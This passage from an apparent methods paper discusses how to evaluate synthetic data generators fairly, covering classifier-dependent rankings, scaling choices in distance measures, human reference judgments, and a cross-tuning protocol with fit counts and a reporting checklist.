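Each of these rankings still depends on one classifier configuration. The molecule and image comparisons used 300 extremely randomised trees, and the text comparison used logistic regression. The choice of classifier also affected which kinds of damage were detected. With AdaBoost, which combines many simple trees, none of the test runs failed the Quality screen and 16.7% failed the Utility screen. With k-nearest neighbours, 14.5% failed Quality and none failed Utility, so neither classifier was stricter on both screens. GUIDE is good at revealing copying and lost diversity, but detecting evaluator-specific bias would require repeating the whole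 procedure with a classifier from another family.

### Distances that need no trained predictor

Some measures compare the real and synthetic tables directly, which removes bias towards a predictor family but requires other choices, such as how to scale the columns. Suppose one person differs from a synthetic row only by 10 years in age, and another only by $10,000 in income. In raw units, the first person is far closer. After dividing by standard deviations of 14 years and $40,000, the differences are 0.71 and 0.25, so the second person is closer. Categorical columns require a similar choice, such as how many years of age a difference in occupation should count for.

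Unequal set sizes can also bias a check for copying. Kindji and colleagues measure how often a synthetic row is closer to the training set than to the test set, and treat a rate of 0.5 as safe. But their training sets were about 1.5 times as large as their test sets. Unless they compared equal-sized samples from the two, even a new real row would be closer to the training set about 60% of the time, so the neural generators' rates of about 0.62 may indicate almost no copying.

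A distance measure may also miss properties that users need. For example, comparing columns one at a time can give a perfect score to a generator that destroys every relation between them. In Kindji and colleagues' results, most generators scored about 0.96 on this comparison and a copy of the training data scored 0.99, so the comparison barely distinguished between the generators. Distance measures are useful alongside predictors from different families but are a poor substitute for them.

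### People and laboratories

When all the available evaluators might share a weakness, the final reference is human judgement or a laboratory test. A chemist can make a proposed molecule and measure whether it binds to its target protein. For a synthetic table of patient records, the nearest equivalent is to train a model on the table and test that model on real patients whose records weren't available when the generator was built.

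Human reference judgments are expensive and can be noisy. Awuni and colleagues asked three people with graduate training in language processing to compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. They excluded one rater under rules set in advance, partly because of poor agreement with the others. The remaining two gave the same verdict on 66.5% of the pairs. Even with perfectly careful raters, a win rate estimated from 400 comparisons has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a true preference of 55% would be hard to distinguish from 50%.

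With a small budget, it makes sense to test cases where the evaluators disagree, since those can show which evaluator is wrong. Some tests should still go to cases that every evaluator rates highly, because those can reveal a weakness that all the evaluators share.

### A minimal protocol

A reasonable minimum for five tabular generators uses CatBoost and a perceptron for tuning, and adds logistic regression for scoring:

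1. Write down the evaluators, the search ranges and the main score before seeing any results.
2. Tune each evaluator once on the real training and validation rows, then fix its settings.
3. Tune every generator separately with CatBoost and with the perceptron, using 50 trials each.
4. Retrain the ten winning versions with five seeds and draw one table from each.
5. Score every table with all three evaluators, along with the real training rows and untuned SMOTE.
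6. Calculate the contrasts, drop each evaluator in turn, and compare the disagreement between evaluators with that between seeds.
7. Measure how close the synthetic rows are to the training rows.

The table counts the training runs for one dataset, with 100 trials to tune each evaluator and one synthetic table per generator trial.

| Step | Generator fits | Evaluator fits |
|---|---|---|
| Tune three evaluators | 0 | 300 |
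| Tune five generators with two families | 500 | 500 |
| Retrain and score ten versions, five seeds each | 50 | 150 |
| Score real rows and SMOTE, five seeds each | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 555 | 980 |

The protocol takes roughly twice the 275 generator fits needed to tune the same five generators with one family. TabDDPM's 110 fits would take a little over three hours at Shrivastava's average of 104 seconds per fit on one processor thread. Drawing five tables per tuning trial, as Kotelnikov and colleagues did, would add 2,000 evaluator fits.

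Random search can remove most of the extra generator fits. Researchers can fit each generator with 50 random settings, score every result with both CatBoost and the perceptron, and select the best setting under each. This reduces the total to 305 generator fits. If the same setting is best under both, there is only one version to score and the contrast is zero. An adaptive search such as Optuna's can't reuse trials this way, because each new setting depends on earlier scores.

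For large image or language models, even one tuning search may require too much compute. In that case, developers should at least use a held-out evaluator and state clearly how they trained the generator. Chandrasegaran and colleagues also ask developers to disclose any auxiliary networks pretrained on other data.

A paper that ranks generators should report:

- the evaluator that guided tuning, the number of trials, and any generator left at its default settings
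- any model or training data that a generator has in common with an evaluator
- every evaluator's score for every generator, beside its score for real data
- the scores from cross-tuning, or a statement that nobody ran it
- the variation between generator seeds separately from the variation between evaluator seeds
- the ranking after removing each evaluator family
- the closeness of synthetic rows to training rows
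- the number of failed runs and how the average treats them. *TabFORGE*, for example, replaces a failed generator's missing score with the other generators' average, which can flatter a generator that often fails.
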